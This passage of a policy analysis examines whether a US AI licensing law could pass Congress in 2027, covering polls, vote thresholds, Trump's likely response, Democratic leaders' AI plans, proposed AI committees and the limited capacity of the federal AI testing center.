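A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and that 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The article does not give the poll's exact question, sample size or dates. More importantly, "guardrails" could mean almost any rule in this debate, so people who want only published safety plans could agree with people who want to ban superintelligence that guardrails are needed.

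The older surveys on advance approval, which found 52% support in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023, are more relevant to licensing. They may have used different questions, so the gap does not show that support rose by 18 points. In a new poll, it would be useful to ask whether companies should need government approval before releasing their most powerful models, and to mention the likely delay.

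In November, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to NBC exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. But that category combines voters who were angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills with those who feared a rogue model, and licensing would do nothing about the bills.

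Public opinion gives Congress a good reason to do something about AI, but legislators could choose a much lighter rule than licensing and still tell voters that they have acted.

### How many votes would a bill need in 2027?

*Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, their largest majority since 2009. They also won about 260 of the 435 House seats. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

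| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | About 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 260 | About 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto would require the votes of about a sixth of House Republicans in the new Congress (30) and a quarter of Republican senators (11), so it would be harder in the Senate.

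Four Republican votes look attainable for some kind of AI bill, since Thune and Cruz were already negotiating one. Political Wire's *Democrats Court Senate Republicans for Deals* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Democratic leaders want to move measures in the first 100 days that could appeal to Republicans. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson 2026), Sarah Binder, a political scientist at Brookings, says that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the political center. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate if they all stood by their votes. Some might not, because defying a president of their own party would be harder than supporting the bill.

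Binder's argument suggests that a blocking power has a better chance of becoming law than a license. Democrats would have to give up whatever a dozen Republican senators disliked most to win their votes, and Cruz has made clear that he dislikes prior approval.

Democrats could try to avoid the 60-vote requirement by changing the Senate's rules, but Greene reports that the party is divided over this. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but a licensing requirement would be hard to fit into one. The president could veto a bill passed either way.

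### Would Trump sign it?

On September 14, Trump said existing authorities were adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies. Reuters took this to mean that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, which left open the option of turning its measures into law. His position has also changed before. In 2026 he accepted a kind of government testing that his administration had shown little interest in a year earlier.

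Congress could make a bill more attractive to the president by overriding state AI laws, which he has wanted since at least 2025. An agreement with China to hold back comparable models would weaken his main objection to slowing down. Either might persuade him to sign a bill that gives the government power to block models. Supporting a licensing requirement would be a bigger reversal, because his June order ruled out using its testing program to create one.

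Congress could also attach AI rules to the annual defense bill, so that Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But that bill had overwhelming support before the veto, and members of both parties tend to remove provisions that might keep a defense bill from passing, as negotiators did with the ban on state AI laws in 2025.

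If Trump refuses to sign and Congress can't override him, the next opportunity comes with a new president in January 2029. Democrats could still hold votes before then. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects them to pass some popular bills that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. House members have never had to vote on licensing, so a vote would at least show how many support it.

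### What have the incoming leaders promised?

AI became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats, which was still open at the end of November. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. His plan includes mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers, kill switches, and a ban on AI that improves itself in ways that could escape human control (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wants new procedures to keep powerful companies from stalling bills indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

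None of these measures is a license, even though Van Hollen was campaigning as the tougher of the two candidates.

Schumer's office said he had spent months working with incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation" for January, but it gave no terms. The most important of those chairs for licensing would be the head of the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, would normally take over from Cruz. Reuters reported that she has contributed to the negotiations over the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, so her committee might start from that draft rather than from a licensing bill.

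House Democrats have also been split. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that favored compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, have since joined Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, to form an AI safety caucus. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one, which suggests the caucus will look for something in between.

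### Would a special committee help?

Several Democrats want a new committee on AI, but they disagree about its form. In September Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in the Senate (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal in a letter published on November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefer a committee of both chambers.

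Hickenlooper's committee would "complement the work" of the existing ones. Unless it could send its own bills to the floor, the Commerce Committee would still decide what happened to a licensing bill. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Slotkin used as her model, had that power. It wrote the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies and required them to hold licenses.

A committee could also have too much to do. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed a select committee whose subjects, according to his office, would include national security, workers, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy. Schumer's 2023 forums also tried to cover too much, though Hickok and Rotenberg fault them mainly for their secrecy. Public hearings would at least make senators say whether they supported licensing.

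### Could the government test the models?

The most likely testing body, CAISI, is in poor shape. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

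CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. If five laboratories each released three models a year, that would leave $1 million to test each model, even if the center spent nothing on its other work, such as studying Chinese models. The $100 million in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would raise that to $6.7 million per model. If each review took 90 days, the center would have three or four models under review at any time. It would need several full teams of experts, and the laboratories could pay those experts much more.

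Money is the easier problem to solve. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding. Congress would then have to provide the money, and the center would need time to hire staff before developers' releases could safely depend on its work.

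Independence may be harder to secure. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of Trump's advisers. Under a licensing system, whoever directs the testers can keep a company's product off the market. Democrats who watched the administration's disputes with Anthropic may not want to give Trump's appointees that power, even if they support licensing in principle.

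A new agency would not necessarily avoid this problem, because Trump would nominate its leader and the Senate would have to confirm that person. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center expects the new Senate to consider almost none of Trump's nominees. Congress could pass a licensing law in 2027 and set it to take effect in 2029, which would give the agency two years to hire staff and develop tests, but the most powerful models would remain unlicensed until then.
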